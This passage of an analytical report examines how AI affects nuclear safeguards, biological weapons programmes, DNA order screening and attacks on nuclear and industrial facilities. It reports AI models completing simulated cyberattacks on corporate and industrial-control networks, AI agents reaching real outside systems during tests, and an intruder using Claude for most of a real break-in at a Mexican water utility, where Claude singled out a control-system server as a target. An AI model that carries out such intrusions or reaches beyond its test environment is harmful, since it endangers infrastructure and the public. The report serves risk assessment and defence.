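The article gives conflicting accounts of how much the minimum chance of detection, $\pi_0$, affects the risk. In one place it says that raising $\pi_0$ from 0.10 to 0.15 halves the risk when AI improves very fast, but the formula gives a reduction of only about 6 per cent. Elsewhere it says that lowering $\pi_0$ from 0.25 to 0.05 raises the risk by about a quarter, which fits the formula.

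Allison and Herzog also define the elasticity of risk, which measures how strongly risk responds to the index:

$$\varepsilon_R=\frac{\partial R/\partial \mathrm{RAI}}{R/\mathrm{RAI}}$$

However, the reported elasticity figures equal the proportional difference between each scenario's risk and the risk in Disruptive AI, so they add no separate evidence for choosing between better detection and tighter restrictions.

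A more basic problem is that the growth rates in $P(t)$ don't measure how quickly a state gets better at hiding an enrichment plant. They come from the spread of 3D printing, the number of transistors on a chip and general progress in AI. A model that designs better components would speed up a programme but might leave its buildings just as visible. The formula also allows only one chance to detect each programme, when it begins, though a real programme may run for years.

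The order of the scenarios is more reliable than the percentages. Allison and Herzog found that the order stayed the same when they varied six parameters one at a time. If concealment improves faster than detection, undetected programmes become more likely, but the model cannot show whether concealment is improving faster.

### How inspectors can use AI

Inspectors already collect more information than they can easily examine by hand. In 2025, the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 inspection visits and other field checks in 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency also maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

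AI is probably easiest for inspectors to use at sites that a government has declared, because they know what normal operation looks like there. They can use software to pick out unusual moments in camera footage, or a digital twin, which is a computer model that runs alongside the real plant. If the plant's readings differ from the model's, inspectors know where to look. Allison and Herzog cite a 2022 case study of a digital twin for detecting proliferation, and say the IAEA is applying digital twins and machine learning to its monitoring and inspections.

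Finding an undeclared site is much harder. Commercial satellites now photograph much of the world every day, and some sensors can detect heat from reactors or enrichment plants. Software can search far more images than human analysts. A 2024 project that combined heat images with AI showed early promise, but Allison and Herzog caution that fully automatic detection remains difficult because states hide the signs.

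C4ADS's *Signals in the Noise* (2021) describes a two-year project with NTI that used machine learning to search trade records for illicit nuclear trade. In one test, the software reduced more than four million records to 50 new leads. The project found about twice as many potentially high-risk companies and individuals as earlier manual work, and its automated data preparation could save analysts hundreds of hours. These figures measure how well the software narrows a search, but they don't show how often it is right, because each lead still has to be investigated.

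Analysts can also combine different kinds of evidence, which is called data fusion. The organisation preparing to enforce the nuclear test ban treaty uses machine learning to tell nuclear explosions from earthquakes. It combines vibrations in the ground with sound waves in the air and sea and measurements of radioactive particles. AI is relatively well suited to this task because earthquakes provide a constant supply of examples to learn from, while there are far fewer examples of secret enrichment plants.

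Researchers outside government can apply some of the same methods to public information. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies lists a study by Yanliang Pan on how machine learning is changing the way these researchers track nuclear and missile programmes.

The IAEA may be slow to adopt these tools even when they work. Allison and Herzog note that a promising algorithm can go unused for years while officials test it, negotiate access to commercial data and deal with governments' concerns about sovereignty. A weapons programme could adopt AI faster because it needs fewer approvals.

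### Why a good detector gives mostly false alarms

As with Anthropic's nuclear classifier, false alarms can easily outnumber discoveries because secret nuclear sites are so rare. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 10,000 industrial sites could plausibly hide nuclear work and five do. Suppose also that a detector flags 90 per cent of the secret sites and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the innocent ones.

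| | Secret sites | Innocent sites |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 5 | 9,995 |
| Flagged | 4.5 on average | About 500 |

Fewer than one in a hundred alarms would point to a secret site. If inspectors had to visit every flagged site, the false alarms alone would increase the IAEA's field checks for the year by about a sixth. Many visits would need the government's agreement, and a false public accusation could make governments less willing to cooperate.

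A high accuracy figure can therefore be misleading. The detector above is right about 95 per cent of the time, but one that never flags anything would be right 99.95 per cent of the time, because almost every site is innocent. To judge a real system, inspectors need to know what share of secret sites it finds and how many innocent ones it flags.

Data fusion can reduce false alarms. Suppose a second detector uses trade records, has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently. If inspectors investigate only the sites that both detectors flag, about 4 secret sites and 25 innocent ones remain, so roughly one alarm in seven is correct. A third such detector would raise this to about three in four, but requiring all three to agree would miss more than a quarter of the secret sites on average.

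Real detectors are unlikely to be fully independent. A state that disguises a nuclear plant as an ordinary factory may also buy its equipment through a company that appears to supply ordinary factories. Both the satellite images and the trade records would then suggest that the plant is an ordinary factory.

False alarms matter less at a declared site. If software flags a few seconds of camera footage, an inspector can usually review the recording before raising it with anyone. AI can therefore be useful for checking known plants well before it can reliably search a whole country for hidden ones.

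### Explanations and deception

When a computer flags a factory as suspicious, an inspector needs to be able to explain why. If the inspector can say that a building produces more heat than its declared work should, the claim can be checked against other evidence, and the government can offer an innocent explanation. A score of 0.93 is not enough, because officials can't answer an accusation if they don't know what caused it.

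Explanations also help inspectors check whether the software has learned the right thing. Bajema and Zarka stress that a model is only reliable if its training data represent the problem well. Allison and Herzog count only four clear secret nuclear efforts uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. These efforts used different technologies, so software trained on them might easily learn some detail of the sites that has nothing to do with nuclear work, and could then miss a new plant that looked different.

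Governments can also try to deceive the detector by hiding the signs it detects, or by creating misleading ones elsewhere so that analysts waste time on innocent sites. The second tactic would add to the false alarms. AI also makes it easier to fake images and documents, which is a particular danger for researchers who depend on public sources.

Several kinds of evidence make deception harder, since a fake document does not change what a heat sensor records. But software that learns from past cases works less well against a government that has studied the same cases, so human analysts still need to examine some sites that the software classifies as normal.

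### What would show who gains more

At present, AI seems likely to help capable states most with weapon design and other work that was already hard to observe. It seems likely to help inspectors most at declared sites, where they have good data and can easily check an alarm. It remains unclear from these gains alone whether a state could produce fissile material undetected.

The most important evidence would be about whether AI makes enrichment plants smaller or harder to spot. If AI and 3D printing let a state make its own centrifuges without suspicious purchases, or hide them in a much smaller plant, detection would become considerably harder. If AI only made an existing plant somewhat more efficient, inspectors would keep most of their advantage.

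Researchers could test detection tools on old data. For example, they could give a system satellite images and trade records from before the world learned of Iran's undeclared enrichment plant in 2002, then see whether it flagged the site and how many innocent sites it also flagged. The system's training data would have to exclude everything published about the site since then. A harder test would have one team add realistic signs of an invented programme to real data while another team tried to find them, without knowing whether or where they had been added.

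Such tests could also improve Allison and Herzog's model. They set $\theta$ to zero because it seemed reasonable that a programme would have about an even chance of discovery when the two sides are equally capable, and they suggest that future research estimate its real value. Researchers would also need to measure how long the IAEA takes to put a successful tool into use, since a detector that works in a laboratory does not help inspectors until they have it.

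## Does AI help skilled teams and state biological weapons programmes?

AI probably helps a trained biological team more than it helps a novice, and most of the help comes early, when the team is choosing and designing what to make. The evidence is mostly indirect, because the largest laboratory trial tested novices, and claims about experts rest on written tests, legitimate research and specialists' judgement.

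### Why skilled people may gain more

A model's advice is more useful to someone who can tell when it is wrong. A novice may spend weeks on a bad suggestion that an experienced biologist might reject in a minute.

But experts already know much of what a chatbot can explain. AI should therefore help them most with time-consuming work that they could check, such as reading hundreds of papers or comparing thousands of possible designs.

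In 2024, OpenAI gave written questions about biological threats to 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. The larger gain among experts fits the idea that skilled people benefit more from AI, but neither gain was statistically significant, and a good written answer does not show that someone could carry out the experiment.

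More than 50 specialists discussed the same distinction at a June 2025 meeting in Washington that the Future of Life Institute co-organised and funded. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises the discussion. Several participants thought that general-purpose models could put dangerous biology within reach of more people. Others were more concerned that biological design tools could extend what sophisticated actors can attempt.

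The help is uneven across the stages of a weapons programme:

| Stage | How AI might help a skilled team | Support for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Proposing and ranking candidates, searching the literature | Laboratory results from legitimate research |
| Production in quantity | Finding out why a process failed, running automated equipment | Specialists' opinions, which conflict |
| Weaponisation and delivery | Limited help, because the results depend on physical tests | Specialists' opinions and the history of past programmes |

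Faster design may save a programme little time if the later stages take much longer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a programme needs one year for design and five for the later stages. If AI made design four times as fast, the programme would finish nine months sooner, or one-eighth of the total time. If AI shortened the later stages by a fifth, the programme would finish a year sooner. It therefore matters a great deal that the specialists Bajema and Zarka consulted disagreed about scaling up production.

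However, better design could also change what the programme makes. Harvard's Belfer Center considers AI-assisted pathogen design the most consequential long-term threat, and thinks the physical obstacles still matter but are weakening. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, which describes a 2025 workshop with about 25 experts, notes that scientists and policymakers do not fully understand the "ceiling of harm" that frontier models might enable.

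### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that has both peaceful and harmful uses. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks. Together, the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the trial used a harmless virus.

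The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The last column of the table gives the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference.

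| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) | 0.76 |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.06 |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among those with near-full attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.03 |

So few people finished the core tasks that the main comparison is weak evidence about whether AI helped. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent would finish with the internet alone and 40.4 per cent with AI. With the completion rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

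Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success a quarter less likely or more than doubled it. Participants with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

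Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, set the threshold for laboratory skill at an extra 10 per cent of graduates being able to recreate a complex virus. The published counts imply that participants with AI did between about 10 percentage points worse and 7 points better than those without it, so a gain of 10 points looks unlikely for these models and these beginners. It looks even less likely for a real virus project, because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials and did not require participants to combine the separate tasks into one process.

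The trial supports both sides of the debate about tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which specialists had expected to be hard to learn without a mentor. But both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

### Why the trial reveals little about experts or newer models

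Participants had particular trouble assembling DNA, where the models often recommended the wrong sequences or materials. Those with AI first requested materials sooner, but they asked for the right ones about as often as those without it. A professional would have caught many of the models' errors. Hong and colleagues suggest this may explain why their results look less impressive than those of recent studies in which AI systems worked with trained researchers.

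In the trial, participants with more biology experience did not benefit more from AI when growing cells. This is poor evidence about experts because 84 per cent of the participants were beginners, scoring 10 or less on a 30-point scale of experience.

The models tested were also from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues mention newer tools with specialised biological training that make fewer errors in the kind of sequence analysis that held participants back, and they warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Outdated test results are a wider problem. One participant at the Washington meeting noted that research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and tested models from 2022.

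A trial with experienced teams would need to measure how quickly and how well they work, as well as whether they succeed, because professionals may finish the work with or without AI. Finishing in two years instead of three would matter to a state programme.

### AI-designed viruses

The best evidence that AI can help skilled biologists design working organisms comes from viruses that infect bacteria. In September 2025, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, reported using AI to design complete viral genomes. They started from a well-known virus that cannot infect people, made about 300 of the designs in the laboratory, and found that 16 worked.

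A success rate of about one in twenty is quite good for a professional laboratory, which can test hundreds of designs and keep the few that work. It would discourage a beginner, who might not know whether the design or the experiment had failed. This result illustrates why design tools are more useful to people who already have skill and equipment.

This result falls well short of an AI-designed human pathogen. The bacterial virus has a very small genome, and scientists can quickly see whether it kills bacteria in a dish. No comparable test would show how a new virus spreads between people. A state could run tests in animals or cell cultures, but these are slower and do not reliably predict what happens in humans. The researchers did not try to design a more dangerous human virus, so the claim that AI could do so is an inference from their work.

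The developers of the AI model left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. This makes the model less useful for designing such viruses, but the protection is incomplete when anyone can download and modify a model. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, in a paper for the Washington meeting, suggests that someone could train an open model further on pathogen data. A state would be better placed to do this than a terrorist group, because it may have unpublished data of its own.

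### Can companies recognise AI-redesigned proteins?

A team that designs a new biological component on a computer still has to turn it into physical DNA. Many laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, which compare orders with lists of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. AI could weaken this check by redesigning a protein so that it keeps its function but no longer resembles any listed sequence.

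Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in an article in Science, tested on computers whether four screening programs could recognise proteins of concern that AI had altered. They used openly available AI tools to create more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 such proteins. The programs recognised the original proteins well but missed many of the altered versions. After the researchers and the programs' developers worked together on improvements, the programs caught an average of 97 per cent of the versions most likely to still work.

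Nobody made the proteins, so the study does not show how many would have worked. AI tools can predict a protein's shape well and still get its function wrong. The researchers also restricted the most sensitive data, which outsiders must apply to see. However, the improved programs learned from known design methods, and newer methods could produce versions that the programs miss.

For a determined team, a 3 per cent gap could matter more than it sounds. If a team orders 20 different altered versions and each has an independent 3 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 46 per cent. But a company would probably notice a customer whose orders kept triggering alarms, which is a good reason to check customers as well as sequences.

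DNA screening is most useful against terrorist groups and small teams that depend on commercial suppliers. A government can make DNA in its own laboratories or instruct a domestic company to skip the check. For state programmes, the study is therefore mainly evidence that AI can make a protein's sequence hard to recognise while preserving its function, which also matters when investigators try to trace an attack.

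### Cloud laboratories and hands-on skill

Cloud laboratories could reduce the need for hands-on skill. In 2025, RAND catalogued 15 organisations worldwide that run them, according to the Longterm Wiki. The study found that the remote access and automation that make these laboratories valuable also create weaknesses that someone developing weapons could exploit.

Automation replaces some kinds of tacit knowledge better than others. A robot can measure liquids consistently, so the user does not need steady hands. Sensors and AI can take over some visual judgements, such as whether cells look healthy. But someone still has to decide which experiment to run and recognise when a clean-looking result is wrong. In the near term, automation therefore favours experts, who already have that judgement and mainly gain time.

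Automation could also make it easier to move a process between sites. The staff at Stepnogorsk needed the weapon's designers beside them, but two laboratories with identical machines could run the same software and avoid many small differences in how technicians work. Scaling up from a small experiment to industrial production would still be difficult, because living organisms behave differently in large volumes.

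Some specialists think the problem of tacit knowledge was always exaggerated. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb, and past efforts to write down the steps for producing viruses. If scientists can divide practical skill into smaller abilities and describe each one, an AI model may be able to teach those abilities.

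The bomb-maker's case shows that a determined person can learn more from written sources than experts might expect. But living organisms, unlike explosives, can mutate, die or become contaminated, and one success doesn't show how many people tried and failed. In Hong and colleagues' study, many beginners learned to grow cells but few managed to produce a virus, which suggests that how much people can learn from written sources varies by task.

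Companies that run cloud laboratories could also become a useful safeguard, because customers leave records when they send instructions, pay and receive results. Chaudhry notes that some companies screen requests for dangerous experiments but others do not. A government that builds its own automated laboratory avoids these checks, so remote automation may help states more than the small groups that warnings about it usually focus on.

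### What governments allege about existing programmes

The US State Department (2025) publishes an annual report on whether other countries comply with arms control agreements. The April 2025 edition, which covers 2024, makes different allegations about four members of the Biological Weapons Convention:

| Country | US finding | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme and violates the convention | Absorbed the Soviet programme and is modernising its old military sites |
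| North Korea | Has an offensive programme and violates the convention | Can produce biological agents and alter them genetically |
| Iran | Has not abandoned its intention to do offensive research | Military-linked institutes do work with both peaceful and military uses |
| China | Has done work that raises concerns | Military toxin research, and no proof that it eliminated its old programme |

US officials allege a current weapons programme only in the first two findings. They do not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered scientists to keep open the option of producing weapons. They assess that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s, but say they lack the information to judge whether China eliminated it.

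Outsiders can check little of this. The State Department prepares the report with the agreement of US intelligence agencies, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, so it is probably based on more evidence than it includes. But *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, from the Federation of American Scientists, criticised the 2020 edition for accusing countries while offering little evidence. The findings are best read as the considered opinion of one government, a rival of all four countries.

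The only sentence about AI in the biological part of the 2025 report states that China is probably capable of using publicly available AI tools to advance work related to biological weapons. The Washington Times (2025) reported that China's military "is using" AI in its research, which is a much stronger claim. Almost any country with trained biologists and an internet connection could use public AI tools, so the official statement is not evidence that AI has contributed to a weapon.

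There is more recent evidence that states may still use biological weapons for purposes other than war, such as small, targeted attacks. The Atlantic Council's *Promote the antidote* reports that European governments confirmed in February 2026 that a toxin had killed Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader. An assassination needs far less material than an attack on an army or a city, so the difficulty of large-scale production does little to prevent one. The case has no known connection to AI.

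### Why defence and offence look alike

The Biological Weapons Convention bans agents in types and quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes, rather than banning particular organisms or machines. A laboratory that studies how a virus escapes immunity may be preparing a vaccine or a weapon, and the two projects may differ only in the orders the laboratory has been given.

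The State Department describes this difficulty in Iran, where US officials find it hard to distinguish some of the country's public health research, drug production and defensive work from activities that the convention prohibits. Iran could also use legitimate research as the basis for a weapon if its leaders decided to make one. The findings on Iran are therefore partly about what its government could do later, which is much harder to prove or disprove than what it is doing now.

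Governments try to reduce suspicion by exchanging information about their laboratories every year. More than 110 of the Biological Weapons Convention's 186 members took part in 2024. But nobody verifies the declarations, and the US State Department calls Russia's incomplete and misleading.

AI could make intentions even harder to judge. Early design work on a computer leaves none of the traditional signs of a weapons programme, such as production plants or military training. A model that predicts dangerous mutations could help a country prepare vaccines, but a rival would see a government that knows how to make a virus more dangerous.

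This concern about AI is an inference, although the underlying problem is well documented. A programme would still have to move from computer work to physical work at some point. If it produced weapons for an army, it would need plants, tests and doctrine that intelligence agencies could find. AI would mainly extend the period when nobody can tell what the research is for.

The US Defense Department has announced a project to use AI to detect and identify biological threats sooner. Better detection does little to help anyone build a weapon, so a rival has less reason to fear it than secret defensive work on improved pathogens.

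### Could AI make attacks harder to trace?

Investigators who study a suspicious outbreak usually compare the organism's genome with known samples. If it closely matches a strain from a particular laboratory, they have a lead. The anthrax letters of 2001 show how difficult it can be to trace the source, even in a favourable case. The FBI took nearly seven years to settle on its suspect, and a later review by the US National Academies found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

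An organism that AI had substantially redesigned might have no close relative in any collection. Different states might also use the same public design tool, so the style of a design would be weaker evidence of who made it. And if a cloud laboratory did the physical work, the designer might never have touched the organism. These effects are plausible but remain inferences, because no public case involves an AI-designed weapon.

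Suppose investigators think two states are equally likely to be responsible for an attack, and then find a genetic clue that is 20 times more likely if the first state did it. Their confidence that the first state did it rises from 50 to about 95 per cent. If AI weakens the clue so that it is only twice as likely if the first state did it, their confidence rises to only about 67 per cent. A government might retaliate at 95 per cent but would be reckless to do so at 67, so an attacker who understood this would have less reason to fear retaliation.

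AI can also help investigators. Researchers have trained software to predict which laboratory engineered a piece of DNA from each team's habits. Such software needs many examples from each laboratory, which secret programmes don't provide. Investigators also use non-genetic evidence, such as purchases, travel and intercepted messages. A large state programme produces plenty of this evidence, so AI is more likely to obscure who was responsible for a small attack than for a sustained campaign.

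### Could suspicion revive old programmes?

Fear of a rival's biological weapons has helped start programmes before. Britain and the United States built theirs during the Second World War partly because they feared a German programme, which turned out to be very small. Some Soviet officials later said they had assumed the United States secretly continued its work after renouncing biological weapons in 1969.

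This structural risk can arise even when no government wants biological weapons. Suppose that a government values mutual restraint with its rival at 10, having its own programme at 6 whatever the rival does, and being the only one without a programme at 0. It should show restraint only if it is more than 60 per cent confident that its rival will too. If reports about the rival's AI research lower that confidence from 70 to 50 per cent, the government starts a programme although the rival has done nothing wrong. The rival may then notice and respond.

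The low military value of biological weapons makes such a spiral less likely. If a programme is worth only 2 in the same example, the government needs just 20 per cent confidence in its rival, and even a frightening report may not change its decision. The danger would grow if AI made leaders think biological weapons were becoming more useful, whether or not they were. Chaudhry similarly warns that states could enter an arms race if they believe others are developing AI-optimised weapons or defences.

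The convention offers few ways to settle such suspicions. In 2022 Russia complained to the Security Council that the United States was supporting biological weapons work in Ukraine, which Ukraine denied. The council rejected Russia's proposal for an investigation. The encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* calls the allegation debunked and describes the complaint as the only one that any member had brought to the council under the convention.

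The dispute continued anyway. *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*, an article in the Russian daily Kommersant, reports that in June 2026, as she was leaving her post as US intelligence chief, Tulsi Gabbard published material about some 40 US-linked laboratories in Ukraine. Russia's deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov later complained that the United States and Ukraine had still not answered Moscow's questions. Laboratories that study pathogens are not in themselves evidence of a weapons programme, but after four years of argument the two sides had still not accepted a common finding.

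That dispute arose without AI, and it has not visibly led any country to start a programme. It shows how long an accusation can last when no inspectorate can examine the sites. AI would make it even harder for a government to disprove such an accusation, because a visit to a laboratory does not reveal what its scientists have asked a model to design.

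## Does AI make nuclear and biological facilities easier to attack?

A group that cannot enrich uranium or build a nuclear weapon might try to steal uranium or damage a reactor instead. AI could help it find a weak target and plan an attack more quickly. Public evidence does not show that AI can defeat the security of a well-guarded nuclear site, but attackers are already using AI against water and energy systems that are easier to reach.

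### What nuclear security is meant to prevent

The Frontier Model Forum and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation ran a series of workshops with nuclear security experts in 2025. According to the forum's *Research Update* (2026), the experts consistently ranked two outcomes worst: the theft of material that could go into a nuclear device, and sabotage that released enough radiation to severely harm people and the environment.

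Theft of Category I material causes the most concern because it could lead most directly to a crude bomb. The category starts at 2 kg of plutonium or uranium-233, or 5 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 20 per cent. It covers only unirradiated material. Fuel that has been in a reactor is intensely radioactive, so it is much more dangerous to handle.

Plutonium and enriched uranium require the strictest protection at a quarter and a fifth, respectively, of the IAEA's significant quantities, the amounts inspectors associate with a bomb. These lower thresholds make sense because a thief could steal from more than one place or come back for more.

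Sabotage has no equivalent figure in kilograms. Each state decides what level of radiological harm it considers unacceptable, according to Lackner and Kara's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025). This generally means a release large enough to harm people outside the site. Lackner is a former IAEA nuclear security officer and Kara is an AI safety researcher. Their report grew out of the same workshops.

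### Why several layers protect well

Nuclear sites rely on **defence in depth**, which means an attacker has to get past several independent barriers to reach a target. Under the **graded approach**, the most dangerous targets get the strongest protection. A store of weapons-usable plutonium should be much harder to enter than a building holding low-level waste.

A site under attack has to detect the intruders, delay them and respond, and these steps depend on each other. Suppose intruders need 12 minutes to get through the site's barriers and guards need 8 minutes to arrive. An alarm at the outer fence gives the guards 4 minutes to spare. If the first alarm comes when the intruders are 5 minutes from getting through, the guards arrive 3 minutes late, even though the barriers are just as strong.

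Several independent layers of security can protect a site far better than any one of them alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that a site has four layers and each fails to stop one attacker in ten. If the failures are independent, an attacker's chance of getting through all four is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000.

| Chance that each layer fails | Chance that all four fail |
|---|---|
| 10% for all four | 0.01% |
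| 20% for one, 10% for the others | 0.02% |
| 20% for all four | 0.16% |
| 50% for all four | 6.25% |

Doubling one layer's chance of failure adds 0.01 percentage points to the total. Doubling all four raises the total to 0.16 per cent, rather than the 0.05 per cent it would reach if the effects added up, because the chances multiply. Knowledge that weakens every layer a little can therefore raise the total more than knowledge that weakens one layer a lot.

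Layers can also fail together from a single cause, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that an attacker has the help of an insider who can open all four layers. The overall chance of success is then just over 1 per cent, about a hundred times higher than before. A fifth layer would hardly help if the same insider could open it too. Lackner and Kara worry that AI might help attackers find such shared weaknesses.

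### How AI could help an attacker

Lackner and Kara divide an attack into three phases: target selection, planning and skill building, and execution. The workshop participants generally agreed that AI would help most in the first two, where an attacker has to collect and understand a lot of information.

The civilian nuclear industry publishes a great deal about its plants, including licence applications, environmental studies and court documents. Most attackers could not read it all or understand the technical parts. A frontier model could combine these documents and infer details that officials had withheld. It might also draw on documents about another plant of the same design.

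AI could make attacks more likely to succeed by helping attackers choose targets, even if it doesn't weaken any site. Suppose that 95 out of 100 sites each give an attacker a 0.01 per cent chance of success, and the other five have a flaw that raises the chance to 1 per cent. An attacker who picks a site at random has about a 0.06 per cent chance of success, while one who can identify the flawed sites has a 1 per cent chance, about 17 times higher. The graded approach should limit the damage, because the least protected sites are supposed to hold the least dangerous material.

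The Frontier Model Forum says that in the planning phase, models might help attackers compare plans or write convincing messages to deceive staff. Deception matters because an insider can undermine several layers of security at once. In the execution phase, a model might write code for a cyberattack or produce false data to mislead operators. But Lackner and Kara think that at the highest-risk facilities, an attacker would probably still need physical access to complete the attack.

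The forum concludes that AI may speed up existing threats more than it creates new ones. It describes the capabilities as theoretical and its findings as preliminary. Some participants pointed out that older software could already sift through large amounts of data, so it is unclear how much the newest models add.

Secrecy makes this uplift hard to measure. AI companies can check whether a model produces a plausible plan, but they usually can't find out whether the plan would work at a particular plant. Harmful requests are also hard to filter, because much of the relevant knowledge isn't specifically nuclear. A filter can look for advice on enriching uranium, but building managers ask about alarms and computer networks every day.

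For this reason, the forum suggests that it may be better to concentrate on testing and strengthening nuclear facilities than on testing AI models. Lackner and Kara similarly conclude that the nuclear security community will have to do a disproportionate share of the work. This conclusion suits AI companies, whose industry body funded the workshops, but there is also a good independent reason for it, because attackers can easily remove the safeguards from open-weight models. Lackner and Kara also want developers to stop their models from reconstructing sensitive non-public information.

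Publishing less about nuclear plants would make AI less useful to attackers, but it would also make it harder for local residents and independent engineers to check whether a plant is safe, because they use the same documents. Documents that are already online are hard to withdraw. Lackner and Kara recommend that governments reconsider how much to release, but don't say where the limit should be. A reasonable starting point would be to review the documents together, because a floor plan and an equipment list may each be harmless until someone combines them.

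### AI in simulated cyberattacks

The strongest public evidence about AI and cyberattacks comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, measures progress by how long the tasks that AI can complete would take a human expert. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the tasks that models could complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than that trend predicted.

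AISI also built two simulated networks for models to attack. "The Last Ones" is a corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise. "Cooling Tower" represents an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. Mythos Preview completed the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the corporate attack in 3 of 10.

The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, so its true success rate on that simulation could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. It matters more that the model succeeded at all, because an earlier version had failed the industrial test only a month before.

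AISI had warned that the earlier failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* explains that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial controls. Separating control systems from office networks therefore seems to matter a great deal, even against capable AI.

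The simulations were also much easier than a real attack because the networks were small and had no active defenders, and the models started with access to them. But AI companies have released more capable models since May, and during tests in 2026, AI agents reached real outside systems several times.

Another test involved programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that operate equipment such as pumps and valves. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reports that Claude could help hackers develop strategies for attacking controllers that water utilities and other industries use. This test came closer to real equipment than tests on a simulated office network, but a hacker with such a strategy would still be several steps away from damaging a working plant.

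### Attacks on water and energy systems

An intrusion in Mexico is an early example of a real attacker using AI in this way. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder broke into several government organisations, including the water utility for the Monterrey area. *AI in the Breach*, an analysis by the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, reports that the intruder used Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's models to analyse stolen data.

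The intruder had no known plan to attack industrial equipment. After the intruder asked Claude to explore the utility's office network, Claude identified a server connected to the control systems and treated it as an important target. Attempts to log in to the server failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the control systems.

Dragos says the attack used familiar techniques and gave the intruder no new ability to damage industrial equipment. Claude mainly saved the intruder time, producing tools in hours that would normally have taken days or weeks. OpenAI told Infosecurity Magazine that it had banned the accounts involved (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*).

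The next warning came in August 2026, when the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA reported in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers were using AI-generated code against industrial controllers. Energy and water were among the main targets. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably gathering information and preparing for later disruption. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University notes that the activity mainly involved reconnaissance and testing, not confirmed destructive attacks.

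Attackers can also reach such systems without known help from AI. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* describes a July 2026 attack on 30 water systems in Minnesota that showed signs of Iranian involvement, and does not mention AI in connection with it. The underlying weakness is often a controller that is accessible from the internet. AI makes that weakness easier to exploit, but disconnecting the controller protects against attackers whether or not they use AI.

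### Knowing how to cause damage

Attackers who can reach a controller may still not know how to break the equipment. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that engineering knowledge is the main thing attackers lack. In one case, an intruder at an Israeli food producer destroyed a refrigeration system's compressors by changing its settings. But malware aimed at Israeli water plants never worked, because its developers made mistakes and left the most damaging part unfinished.

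Help Net Security sees Monterrey as the point where AI starts to supply this knowledge. Dragos' findings support the narrower claim that Claude recognised a server was connected to industrial equipment, which the intruder might not have realised. Claude did not show that it knew how to damage a water system, let alone a reactor.

Some states have had the necessary knowledge for decades. Help Net Security describes fast16, a sabotage program whose core parts date from 2005. It quietly altered the results of engineering simulations, including simulations of explosions at densities that matter for nuclear weapons. Its developers clearly understood weapon design and did not need a modern AI model. AI may therefore matter most to groups with good hackers but few engineers.

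### How far these cases are from a reactor

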